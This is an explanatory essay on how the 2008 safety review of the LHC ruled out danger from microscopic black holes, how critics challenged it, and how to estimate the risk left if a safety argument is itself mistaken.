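The physicists who reviewed the LHC's safety in 2008 gave three arguments that microscopic black holes, the main supposed danger, would not cause harm. They meant each argument to hold even if the others failed, which protected the review against many single mistakes. But a handful of people wrote most of the review, and nobody estimated how likely the whole argument was to be wrong.

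### Why black holes became the main worry

To make a black hole, a collider has to squeeze enough energy into a small enough space that it collapses under its own gravity. Ordinary gravity is far too weak for this, so in 1999 the Brookhaven committee could easily dismiss the possibility. But theorists were then exploring the idea that space has extra dimensions too small to notice. If gravity spread into them, it would be much stronger at short distances, and the LHC might make black holes. One of these theorists was Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who later co-wrote the main safety paper.

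The reviewers worried less about strangelets than before because they now had measurements from RHIC. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reported that particles had emerged from RHIC's collisions in the proportions expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. It compared making a strangelet in those collisions to making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, with a lower density of the protons and neutrons that a strangelet needs. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the results, which supported using iron in place of gold in the argument from the Moon.

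CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation to address the risk from black holes. In 1974 Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes emit particles and lose mass, the smallest ones fastest. One made at the LHC should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody has observed this radiation from a black hole, and Ord and colleagues point out that physicists had proposed using colliders to test Hawking's theory. If the theory was wrong, the 2003 report gave no assurance about black holes.

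### Evaporation

Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* by working out what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Mangano was a theorist at CERN.

They still thought evaporation almost certain. They admitted that Hawking's original derivation relies on apparently invalid assumptions, since it uses waves of far higher frequency than the theory can describe. Other derivations avoid those waves and give the same result. More generally, we should expect black holes to decay because in quantum physics an object decays unless a conservation law forbids it. If two colliding particles can merge into a black hole, it carries no conserved quantity that would stop it from breaking up into ordinary particles again.

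This defence would fail only if Hawking were wrong about small black holes and the general rule about decay also failed for them, which would be a deep theory error.

### Electric charge

Suppose black holes are stable after all. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays of at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But, as with strangelets, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move much faster than one made at the LHC, and might pass straight through the Earth.

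Electric charge would remove this difference. Most of these black holes would form from charged quarks and so start with a charge, and physicists have measured well how matter slows charged particles. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV. (A TeV is a trillion electronvolts, and the LHC's design energy is 14 TeV per collision.) The Sun would stop ones of well over 100 TeV. Both have survived billions of years of such collisions, so charged black holes must be harmless or never form. Observer selection weakens the evidence from the Earth and Sun, but charged black holes would also stop in white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, and we could have survived the loss of white dwarfs.

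This defence fails if black holes quickly lose their charge without evaporating. They could lose it through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles and the black hole absorbs the ones that cancel its charge. But this mechanism depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so a mistake about those principles would probably rule out both. The black holes would then be stable but charged, and cosmic rays would already have tested whether such black holes are dangerous. An error that undermines the argument from evaporation would therefore tend to strengthen this defence.

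Giddings and Mangano found a possible exception to this. The Schwinger mechanism works outside the horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing returns, whereas Hawking radiation involves both sides of it. Unknown physics at the horizon might therefore stop evaporation without stopping the Schwinger mechanism. They knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but could not strictly rule it out.

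### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A stable black hole with no charge interacts with matter only through gravity. If it were moving fast, neither the Earth nor the Sun could stop it, so their survival doesn't show that such a black hole is harmless. Most of the paper deals with this case.

Giddings and Mangano first calculated how fast such a black hole would grow if it settled inside the Earth. It gains mass at the rate

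dM/dt = π r² ρ v

where r is the distance from which it can capture matter, ρ is the density of the surroundings, and v is the speed at which it and the matter approach each other. At first its gravity has to pull individual nuclei away from the electric forces that hold them in place. Once its reach exceeds the size of an atom, matter flows into it like a fluid.

The time the black hole would take to threaten the Earth depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one. With eight or more, it would take about 100 billion years, far longer than the Sun will last. With seven, it would take between 6 and 80 billion years. With six, tens of thousands of years might be enough, and with five the time could also be short. The dangerous cases are those where gravity stays abnormally strong out to more than about 20 nanometres.

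For those cases they turned to white dwarfs, which pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A particle crossing a white dwarf meets more than a million times as much matter as it would crossing the Earth. By their calculation, that much matter would stop a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray, at least in the dangerous cases. The black hole would then consume the star about 19,000 times faster than a similar one would consume the Earth. If a white dwarf has survived for a billion years, the Earth should be safe for about 19 trillion years.

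A suitable white dwarf must be heavy enough to stop the black holes and have a weak magnetic field, because a strong field drains the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano listed eight such stars, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They noted that another measurement gave a lower mass for the oldest one, but three others were at least about a billion years old. Even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons of the same energy, each star should have trapped more than a hundred black holes in 50 million years on the most cautious assumptions.

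This argument rules out any case in which gravity is abnormally strong at distances beyond about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth would be in danger only if gravity were abnormally strong at distances of more than 20 nanometres, so the safety margin is more than a factor of ten. As in the 1946 ignition report, Giddings and Mangano used pessimistic values throughout, assuming that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars.

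Neutron stars are even denser, but their magnetic fields keep out most of the cosmic rays that matter. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered black holes made in a companion star, which could fly freely into the neutron star, and black holes made by neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not affect. This evidence fails only if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei and the expected neutrinos are either missing or interact unusually weakly.

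The argument from white dwarfs would fail if astronomers were badly wrong about all the suitable stars, or if neutral black holes could pass through them without being stopped. It would also fail if something prevented a black hole from growing in a white dwarf but still allowed it to do harm on Earth.

### What the defences have in common

The arguments from charge and from dense stars both assume that a cosmic ray makes the same objects as an LHC collision of equal energy, an assumption that relativity supports very strongly. They also use the same measurements of how many high-energy cosmic rays there are, but these would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

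All three defences treat the dangerous object as a black hole, and most of the calculations assume it is heavy enough for existing theory to describe. The defences also share two authors, so they protect less well against a blind spot than arguments devised by different people would. Another group, Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker, reached the same conclusion in 2008, but by similar reasoning.

### The report from CERN's safety group

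Ellis and colleagues were the five members of CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group. Four of them worked in CERN's theory division, including Mangano, who co-wrote the paper the group relied on. According to *The Black Hole Case*, Giddings and Mangano gave the group their paper before showing it to the public or to other physicists.

The group concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter from the LHC. It estimated that natural collisions across the visible universe had already amounted to the equivalent of 10³¹ LHC programmes. This is strong evidence that the LHC would not cause vacuum decay, but much weaker evidence that neutral black holes would be harmless, because most of those collisions happened in ordinary stars, which could not have stopped such black holes. *The Black Hole Case* points out that this part of the argument relied on eight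 white dwarfs, although the group wrote about dense stars in general.

The safety claims were stronger in statements further removed from the calculations. Giddings and Mangano declined to treat the evidence from neutrinos as certain, but CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called the group's work a "proof" of safety. CERN wrote on its public website that every theory that predicts microscopic black holes at the LHC also predicts that they would disintegrate immediately. But in a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002, some could last much longer.

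### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, shortly before the LHC started up, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) described a black hole that would be dangerous on Earth but harmless to a white dwarf. The paper used a model in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it gains mass.

In Plaga's example, a black hole comes to rest inside the Earth and grows to about a kilogram within milliseconds. It radiates 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second. The radiation pushes back incoming matter until the black hole absorbs only as much as it emits, so it stops growing. On Earth the heat would be catastrophic. In a white dwarf, a similar black hole would produce only about a ten-thousandth of the power the star gives off, so astronomers would not notice it.

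Giddings and Mangano considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never radiate, and treated the second kind as the worst case. Plaga suggested that a black hole between these two extremes might be worse, which was a good place to look for a modelling error.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had overstated the radiated power by a factor of 10²³. A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its radius, R, so the power it radiates is proportional to 1/R². With Plaga's radius of 10⁻⁷ metres, the power is about a tenth of a microwatt. Plaga had calculated the power from the mass, using a formula that holds only for black holes in ordinary four-dimensional space-time. A four-dimensional black hole with the masses Plaga considered would have a radius at least 10¹⁵ times smaller, and would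 therefore be far hotter.

Plaga replied in a 2009 revision that the standard formula did not apply. His calculation followed Casadio and Harms and used the four-dimensional formula only to set the overall scale of the radiation.

Giddings and Mangano were right about the power. Plaga followed a published formula faithfully, but the formula is not credible at the point that determines the answer. Setting the scale that way makes a large black hole as bright as a minute one, although the scenario is supposed to make its radiation weaker than usual. Radiation of a tenth of a microwatt could not hold back matter, so the black hole would consume a white dwarf, and the ages of these stars would again be evidence of safety.

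The model's creators, Casadio, Fabi and Harms, also disagreed with Plaga. In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), they found that the black holes would evaporate while still microscopic. Their result depends on the mass at which a black hole starts to behave as if space-time had four dimensions. They tried values up to 10,000 kilograms, and Plaga replied that growth becomes catastrophic above about 13,000. They had put the experimental limit at 1,000 kilograms, but their own formula gives nearly 100,000, so Plaga was right that they had not covered the whole range. They also set the scale of the radiation in the way Giddings and Mangano had rejected. They acknowledged that the radius in their model jumps by 19 powers of ten at the transition, and that this region probably needs a better description. Their paper therefore adds little to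 the case for safety, which rests on the white dwarfs.

Plaga's other objection was better. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes with at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong (the Planck mass), because the theory is unreliable below that. Plaga argued that lighter ones might interact more weakly with matter and escape from white dwarfs. In six dimensions, a less than tenfold reduction in interaction strength could be enough. Giddings and Mangano's reply did not address this. Neutron stars make the objection less worrying, because a particle crossing one meets thousands of times more matter than in a white dwarf. But that evidence depends on the properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos.

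Plaga also proposed precautions that did not depend on settling the physics. CERN could roughly double the collision energy at each step, instead of going straight to more than five times the previous record. It could also watch for signs of long-lived black holes and stop the machine if it saw any. CERN planned to record and analyse only about one collision in ten million, which Plaga thought too few. Technical problems later led CERN to start at 3.5 times the previous record.

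### A limit of 1,000 expected deaths

Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the LHC's safety argument would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the most we would accept is L expected deaths, the total risk must satisfy

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ L

The floor must therefore meet the same limit:

P(X|¬A) P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L

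With L set at 1,000 deaths, the floor must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues then supposed, generously in their view, that the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error. The chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below

1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻³

or 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final word. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative. A thousand deaths is a lenient limit compared with the one that Kent derived from nuclear waste rules, which would require a chance of disaster given error of about 1 in 100 billion for each year of running.

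The physicists argue that the true figure is far below 0.15%, because most errors would not lead to disaster. Even if Giddings and Mangano were completely wrong about white dwarfs, the Earth would be safe unless several other conditions held. Gravity would have to become strong at the LHC's energies, which they considered possible but somewhat unlikely. Black holes would have to be stable, against almost everything physicists believe about quantum theory, and yet lose their charge. The number of dimensions would have to allow rapid growth, and at least one black hole would have to be slow enough for the Earth to capture, though most would escape. If strong gravity and stable, neutral black holes each had a chance of 1 in 100, those two conditions alone would bring the figure down to 0.01%.

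This reasoning is persuasive for mistakes about stars, cosmic rays or arithmetic, which are probably the most common kind, but less so for a danger nobody has thought of or a deep error in quantum theory, which could make several of the unlikely conditions true together. How persuasive it is overall therefore depends on what share of the possible errors are of these deeper kinds. That share is probably below 0.15%, but neither Giddings and Mangano nor CERN's safety group tried to estimate it.

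### How could a court judge the review?

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had also criticised RHIC, sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting, Physics World reported. The court dismissed the case without ruling on the physics. CERN's director-general, Robert Aymar, said that with the new report the laboratory had completed every necessary safety evaluation.

A judge cannot check a paper like Giddings and Mangano's, and most of the people who can are particle physicists, who have an interest in the experiment going ahead. Johnson argues that courts should review such risks anyway, and that they can do so by examining how the experts reached their conclusion. A judge can ask who chose the reviewers, whether outsiders saw the work in time to criticise it, and whether the official summary matches the calculations.

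Johnson also notes that the case for safety changed. Physicists first dismissed the risk from black holes on the grounds that colliders could not make them. When new theories undermined this argument, CERN relied on evaporation, and when people questioned evaporation, it turned to evidence from white dwarfs. Defenders of the LHC can fairly reply that a safety review is meant to find better arguments. But physicists had expressed great confidence in arguments they later felt the need to replace.

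Evidence of this kind affects estimates of P(¬A), the chance that the argument is unsound. It has little bearing on P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, and Johnson accepts that none of it means the LHC is dangerous. A court could reasonably use it to demand an independent review, but it would be weak grounds for a permanent ban. The reviewers also had a personal interest in avoiding a disaster, since it would have killed them and their families too.

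### What years of running have shown

The LHC has collided protons since 2009 without destroying the Earth. This rules out rapid disasters, subject to observer selection, but not slow ones. In the six-dimensional case, a black hole trapped in 2010 could grow for tens of thousands of years before anyone noticed.

The LHC's measurements are more informative than the Earth's survival. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, report that searches had by then found no sign of extra dimensions and put the Planck mass above 3.5 TeV. Giddings and Mangano assumed that the lightest possible black hole has three times the Planck mass, which is then at least 10.5 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov estimate that 50% to 70% of a collision's energy goes into a black hole, or at most 9.8 TeV at the LHC. On these assumptions, the LHC cannot make the black holes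 covered by the 2008 review. The lighter objects in Plaga's second objection remain possible, because the theory does not describe them reliably.

### Higher-energy colliders

CERN is studying a much larger machine, the Future Circular Collider, which could eventually collide protons at about 100 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the black hole analysis for that energy and found the defences weaker than at the LHC.

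Sokolov and Pshirkov concluded that the ages of white dwarfs still rule out stable charged black holes. For neutral ones in six dimensions, white dwarfs rule out only cases with a Planck mass below 7.3 TeV, because heavier black holes are harder to stop. The new collider might make black holes with a Planck mass of up to about 14 TeV, so the range between these values remains open. They expect that better data on cosmic rays and neutrinos could close this gap, as could the discovery of old neutron stars near the centre of the galaxy. Until then, safety in this range depends on the theoretical argument that such black holes would evaporate.

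They also found that Giddings and Mangano had simplified one step in the unsafe direction. The 2008 paper gave every black hole the lowest possible mass, and so underestimated how many the Earth would trap. At 100 TeV, the estimate would be between 50% and 70% of the true figure. This did not undermine the paper's main argument, which already assumed that the Earth would trap some.

No newer analysis of this kind seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) cites safety studies on topics including helium leaks, earthquakes and evacuation. The project's first stage would collide electrons and positrons at far lower energies than the LHC's, so CERN has time to commission a new review before it builds the proton collider.

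## How large is the risk that remains because an argument may be wrong?

Nobody can estimate the remaining risk to within several powers of ten. The chance of an argument error is the easier of the floor's two factors to estimate, because scientists' past mistakes are on record. For a carefully checked argument in physics, it is probably between 1 in 10,000 and a few per cent. The other factor, the chance of catastrophe if the argument contains an error, depends mainly on how dangerous the test seemed before anyone produced the argument, and sensible people can disagree about that by a factor of many millions.

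### How often do journals retract papers?

Ord and colleagues begin with retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. They cite a 2007 analysis of MEDLINE, a database covering more than 5,000 biomedical journals, in which Cokol, Iossifov and others found that journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. Papers in leading journals get far more scrutiny than the rest, so Cokol's group also modelled the retraction rate if papers in every journal got as much. They estimated a rate between 0.1% and 1%, or 16 to 160 times the raw figure.

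Retractions have since become much more common. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* found 14,717 retracted papers among the 24.5 million added to the PubMed index between 1999 and 2022, or 6 in 10,000, nearly ten times Cokol's raw rate. Nature's *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (2023) reported a record number of retractions that year. The rate had already passed 0.2% in 2022, by Nature's count as quoted by Borgesius. In January 2026, Retraction Watch (2026) had more than 63,000 retractions in its database. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) found that retractions were still growing much faster than publications.

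The raw rate is now inside the range that Cokol's group modelled, but this doesn't confirm the model, because much of the rise comes from publishers retracting sham papers and papers with fraudulent peer reviews. Nobody suspects that the results in the ignition or collider reports were invented, so the relevant retractions are those for honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues write that most retractions are of this kind, citing a study that put the share at 62% between 1982 and 2002. Later counts put the share lower. The trade magazine MM+M describes a study of 2,047 retracted papers in which error accounted for 21.3%, and fraud or suspected fraud for 43.4%. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* gives 21.5% for error and 63.0% for misconduct, in a sample of 181.

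If about a fifth of retractions are for honest mistakes, journals retract only about 1 to 4 papers in 10,000 for that reason. The true rate of serious mistakes must be higher, because a journal retracts a paper only if somebody notices the flaw and thinks it serious enough. A count of retractions would also miss cases like the Brookhaven committee's RHIC report, where the committee dealt with the problems by revising the report.

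### Slips in calculation

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they looked at hospitals, where lives depend on simple calculations by staff. Studies of drug charts found errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of these errors were in the dose, so roughly 1% to 2% of doses were wrong. Risk analysts probably do better, because they are used to arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better. They consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable guess for the chance of an error in each simple calculation.

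At that rate, an argument with 30 calculations has a 3% chance of containing at least one slip, and an argument with 300 has a 26% chance. Most slips are harmless, like the wrong collision rate in the first RHIC report. Ord and colleagues also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Businesses use such spreadsheets every day, so they must survive most of the errors.

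Expert reviewers sometimes miss very simple mistakes that matter. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because of a design defect. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, who was "dumbfounded" that his engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the defect. The engineers at least had a test that could reveal the mistake before the collider started.

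### Error bars that are too narrow

Physicists state an uncertainty with each measurement, and later measurements show how well they judged it. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, counted how often a new measurement of a quantity such as the speed of light fell more than 2.3 stated uncertainties away from the old one. If the old uncertainties had been right, this would have happened about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that it happened about 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the quantity.

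One of the surprises was Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge on the electron. It was wrong by three times its uncertainty because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and the error went unnoticed for 15 years. Another concerned CP violation, a slight difference in the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff knew of no explanation.

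This overconfidence does not seem to lessen as physicists' measurements improve. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of the lifetime of a free neutron. The errors shrank over the years, but the stated uncertainties shrank in proportion.

The largest study of this kind is by Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, who collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired up the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two results by their combined uncertainty:

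z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and u₁ and u₂ are their stated uncertainties. Results of 10 ± 1 and 16 ± 1, for example, differ by 6 and have a combined uncertainty of 1.4, so z is about 4.2. If errors followed the usual bell curve and scientists judged their uncertainties correctly, z would exceed 5 about once in 1.75 million pairs. The real disagreements were far more frequent:

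| Measurements | z above 3 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Seven physical constants | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Bell curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically zero |

Bailey's figures give little support to Ord and colleagues' suggestion that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones. Physicists were about as good as medical researchers at judging their uncertainties. They did no better with important quantities, since the seven constants, which include the speed of light and the strength of gravity, have some of the worst figures in the table.

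Extra margin also protects less than the bell curve suggests. For the constants, doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 uncertainties reduces the share of disagreements only from 7.8% to 2.9%. Large errors usually come from something nobody had considered, and such errors have no typical size. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. Its scientists took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one piece of equipment. At LEP, an earlier CERN collider, leakage currents from local electric trains disturbed the magnets for five years before anyone suspected the trains.

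A surprise of this kind would not necessarily defeat a safety argument. Bailey measured errors against the stated uncertainty, which may be tiny compared with the quantity measured. Millikan's result was only 0.6% off, so an argument with a safety factor of two could have used it without harm. Giddings and Mangano's argument from white dwarfs has a margin of more than a factor of ten, and the limits in such arguments are deliberately conservative, so about half of all surprises would make the true margin wider. Bailey's results are better evidence about scientists' judgement than about how often safety arguments fail. When careful physicists put the chance of a large error at one in a million, such errors have often occurred a few times in a hundred.

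### Which record applies to a safety argument?

The estimates so far range from about 1 in 10,000, the rate at which journals retract papers because of honest mistakes, to 10% or more for overconfident measurements. Choosing among them requires deciding what a safety argument most resembles. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Every argument belongs to many classes with different error rates, and the data don't show which class is the right one.

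A paper that sets an upper limit on the risk from a collider should be less likely to contain an error than an average paper, because its authors know that a mistake could be fatal, they choose pessimistic values, and hostile readers check it line by line. But the argument is long, it concerns conditions that nobody has produced before, and most of the people able to check it want the experiment to go ahead.

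Bailey's data show how much the choice of class can matter. He looked separately at the six national laboratories that had reported the most comparisons of basic standards, such as those for length and mass. Their results came much closer to the bell curve. The curve that fits them best implies disagreements of more than five uncertainties a few times in 10,000, which is still hundreds of times as often as the bell curve predicts. But this reliability did not carry over to the same laboratories' other measurements, such as the mercury in salmon, where their results were nearly as erratic as everyone else's.

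Hammitt and Shlyakhter point to weather forecasters as experts who judge their uncertainty well. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 30%, it rains about 30% of the time, because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether it rained. People who assess the risk that a test will destroy the world have neither advantage, and even if the test goes well, they still don't know whether their argument was sound.

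The ideal evidence would be a count of the unsound arguments in a large sample of heavily checked safety arguments about unprecedented tests. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are unsound would take about 3,000 arguments, all of them sound, and physicists have written only a handful. Critics found flaws in the RHIC reviews, and Castle Bravo's planners failed to foresee its fallout. These cases are discouraging, but people remember them partly because something went wrong, so they may overstate how often such arguments are unsound.

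Judging from the RHIC reviews alone, someone might put the chance of an error in a safety argument closer to one half than to 1 in 1,000. Even then, the floor need not be enormous. Errors are common but mostly harmless if the term includes gaps that a later paper can repair, and rarer but more dangerous if it includes only mistakes that leave no good reason to believe in safety. Either definition works if the same one is used for both factors of the floor. Multiplying the share of statistical results that contain a slip (11%) by the chance of catastrophe after a total failure of the argument would exaggerate the risk.

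Shlyakhter proposed widening every stated uncertainty by a standard amount, based on past errors in similar estimates. He meant this to apply to unlikely disasters too, such as an extreme rise in sea level. The method suits forecasts that come with a range, such as those of a bomb's yield. It would not have helped with the short-lived strangelets that the first RHIC reviews overlooked, because the reviewers had no estimate to widen.

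### What is left if the argument fails?

If a safety argument fails, the reader knows roughly as much about the risk as they did before hearing it. The natural estimate of P(X|¬A) is therefore the prior, the probability the reader would have given the catastrophe without the argument.

Suppose reviewers examine a million proposed tests, of which one in ten would be disastrous. In 1 case in 1,000, they make an error that leads them to declare the test safe whether or not it is, and in the rest they get the right answer. Errors therefore lead them to approve 100 of the 100,000 dangerous tests and 900 of the harmless ones. Of these 1,000 tests approved through error, 10% are dangerous, the same share as among all the proposed tests. The reviewers approve about 900,000 tests in total, so the chance that an approved test is disastrous is about 1 in 9,000.

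This assumes that reviewers are as likely to be wrong about a dangerous test as about a harmless one, which may not be true. People tend to recheck unwelcome answers and accept welcome ones, which Ord and colleagues mention as a likely source of bias in risk assessment. Suppose reviewers who find a danger keep revising their work and, in one case in ten, persuade themselves that there is none. They then approve about 10,000 of the dangerous tests, and the chance that an approved test is disastrous rises to more than 1%. More than nine in ten of the approvals that rest on an unsound argument would be for dangerous tests, so P(X|¬A) would be much higher than the prior.

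Johnson reports that in 2010 John Ellis, who had worked on CERN's safety report, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always rebuts the latest speculation, and he added that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate this. But a review that would have reached the same verdict whether or not there was a danger provides no evidence either way, so the estimated risk stays at its prior value.

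How far to move from the prior also depends on the kind of mistake. A wrongly copied number is no evidence about whether the test is dangerous, and it doesn't affect arguments that don't use it. But if the LHC's safety argument failed because quantum theory is wrong about small black holes, physicists would have reason to doubt much else they believe about these black holes, and the danger would look more likely than before.

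### A low prior and a high prior

Ord and colleagues write that few people would dispute that we know very little about P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, writes that it "may be fairly high". Someone who regards the feared catastrophe as fantasy would call it negligible. The size of the remaining risk depends mostly on which view is right.

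The essay *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* describes how a high prior can arise. A person first hearing of certain dangers might reasonably give them a probability of around 10% of being a huge threat to human survival. Clear evidence can then lower that estimate a long way, but when a danger is hard to analyse, no such evidence is found and the estimate stays near 10%. In 1942 the Berkeley theorists might have started from a similar figure for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because they knew that the fusion of nitrogen releases energy and that their bomb would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth.

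For a low prior, take one in a billion. A person might choose it because matter seems to be generally stable, which was the reassurance that David Hawkins offered in the Manhattan Project's official history. With the chance of an argument error set at 1 in 1,000, the two priors give

high prior: 10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

low prior: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

In a world of 8 billion people, the high prior gives 800,000 expected deaths and the low prior gives less than 0.01, so the floors differ by a factor of 100 million. Raising the chance of an argument error from 1 in 10,000 to 10%, which covers almost its whole plausible range, raises the floor by a factor of only 1,000.

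| Chance of catastrophe given an error | Floor if 1 argument in 10,000 is unsound | Floor if 1 argument in 10 is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

The low prior needs more defence than the high one. People can sometimes justify very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues repeat Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that running a lottery requires correctly predicting chances of less than one in a million. But lottery organisers know exactly how their lottery works, and they have sold enough tickets to check the odds. For a test without precedent, a prior of one in a billion has to come from a further argument, which may also be wrong.

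The prior also has to be independent of the argument that is assumed to have failed. A physicist who has read the ignition report will find it hard to say how likely ignition would be if the report were unsound, because the report's reasoning is what makes ignition seem absurd. Anyone who uses that impression as a prior is counting the same evidence twice.

History doesn't provide a prior either. The vast number of new experiments that haven't destroyed the world suggests a low figure, but it is weak evidence about the very few that led physicists to ask beforehand whether the world would survive. Observer selection further weakens the evidence from this perfect record.

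### Would the same reasoning forbid dropping a pencil?

No argument can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. If a tiny chance of catastrophe is enough to stop a collider, it seems it should also be enough to stop anyone from doing anything.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way in which a falling pencil could destroy the world. It is therefore just as likely that *not* dropping the pencil would be disastrous, and the two expected losses cancel out. A decision depends on the difference between the two risks:

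P(X if we act) − P(X if we do not act)

For the pencil, both terms may be above zero, but there is no reason to think one is larger than the other, so holding on to the pencil gives no protection.

They also say that their method relies only on a weak form of decision theory, so it could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed. This claim is too strong, because even correct decision theory gives bad advice when it uses bad probabilities.

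The reply about symmetry works for pencils but not for colliders. Once physicists have described a mechanism, such as a strangelet that absorbs nuclei, the two risks no longer match, because running the collider might make a strangelet and leaving it off would not. Even if the chance is only one in a trillion, the risks still differ by that amount if nobody can name a similar danger in leaving the collider off.

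How much that difference matters depends on what counts as a loss. Among 8 billion people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, and almost any benefit would outweigh it. But Bostrom argues that extinction would also prevent all future lives, of which the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶. The same chance then means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. If future lives count, even a very far-fetched mechanism could be reason enough to forbid an experiment, which is close to the result predicted in the pencil objection.

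Anyone who counts future lives among the possible harms of running the collider must also count them among the possible benefits. Knowledge from the experiment might help people avoid some other disaster. If the chance of that is also one in a trillion, and the other disaster would have been as bad, the benefit cancels the risk and the collider is back in the same position as the pencil. But nobody can estimate that chance, and it seems too convenient to assume that it exactly matches the risk.

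A better approach is to ask where the mechanism came from, since anyone can invent a story in which a harmless act ends the world. Nitrogen fusion is a real reaction that releases energy, so the danger to the atmosphere was not far-fetched in 1942. Strange matter is hypothetical, but physicists had proposed it for reasons unrelated to colliders. Rainer Plaga's slowly radiating black hole needed extra dimensions of a particular kind and a formula that its critics rejected. The prior should fall from each of these cases to the next, and fall again for the pencil, which has no mechanism. Only for the pencil is there a good reason to treat the difference between the two risks as zero.

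Bostrom's cave example fits the middle of the series. An empty cave is unsafe for someone who can't tell whether it contains a hungry lion. The visitor's caution is reasonable because we know that lions exist and use caves, and because staying outside avoids them. How long the visitor should hesitate depends on how common lions are in the area. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for strangelets.

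### Should anyone put a number on it?

Bostrom thinks decision-makers must allow for the chance of error, because an ideally reasonable observer would. He writes that for poorly understood phenomena and new technologies, the chance of error often outweighs the calculated risk. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, using an imaginary election model.

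Johnson accepts the premise but considers the calculated risk "virtually meaningless" if the chance of a mistake is many times larger. He would rather have courts examine how the experts worked and what interests they had than ask for a corrected number.

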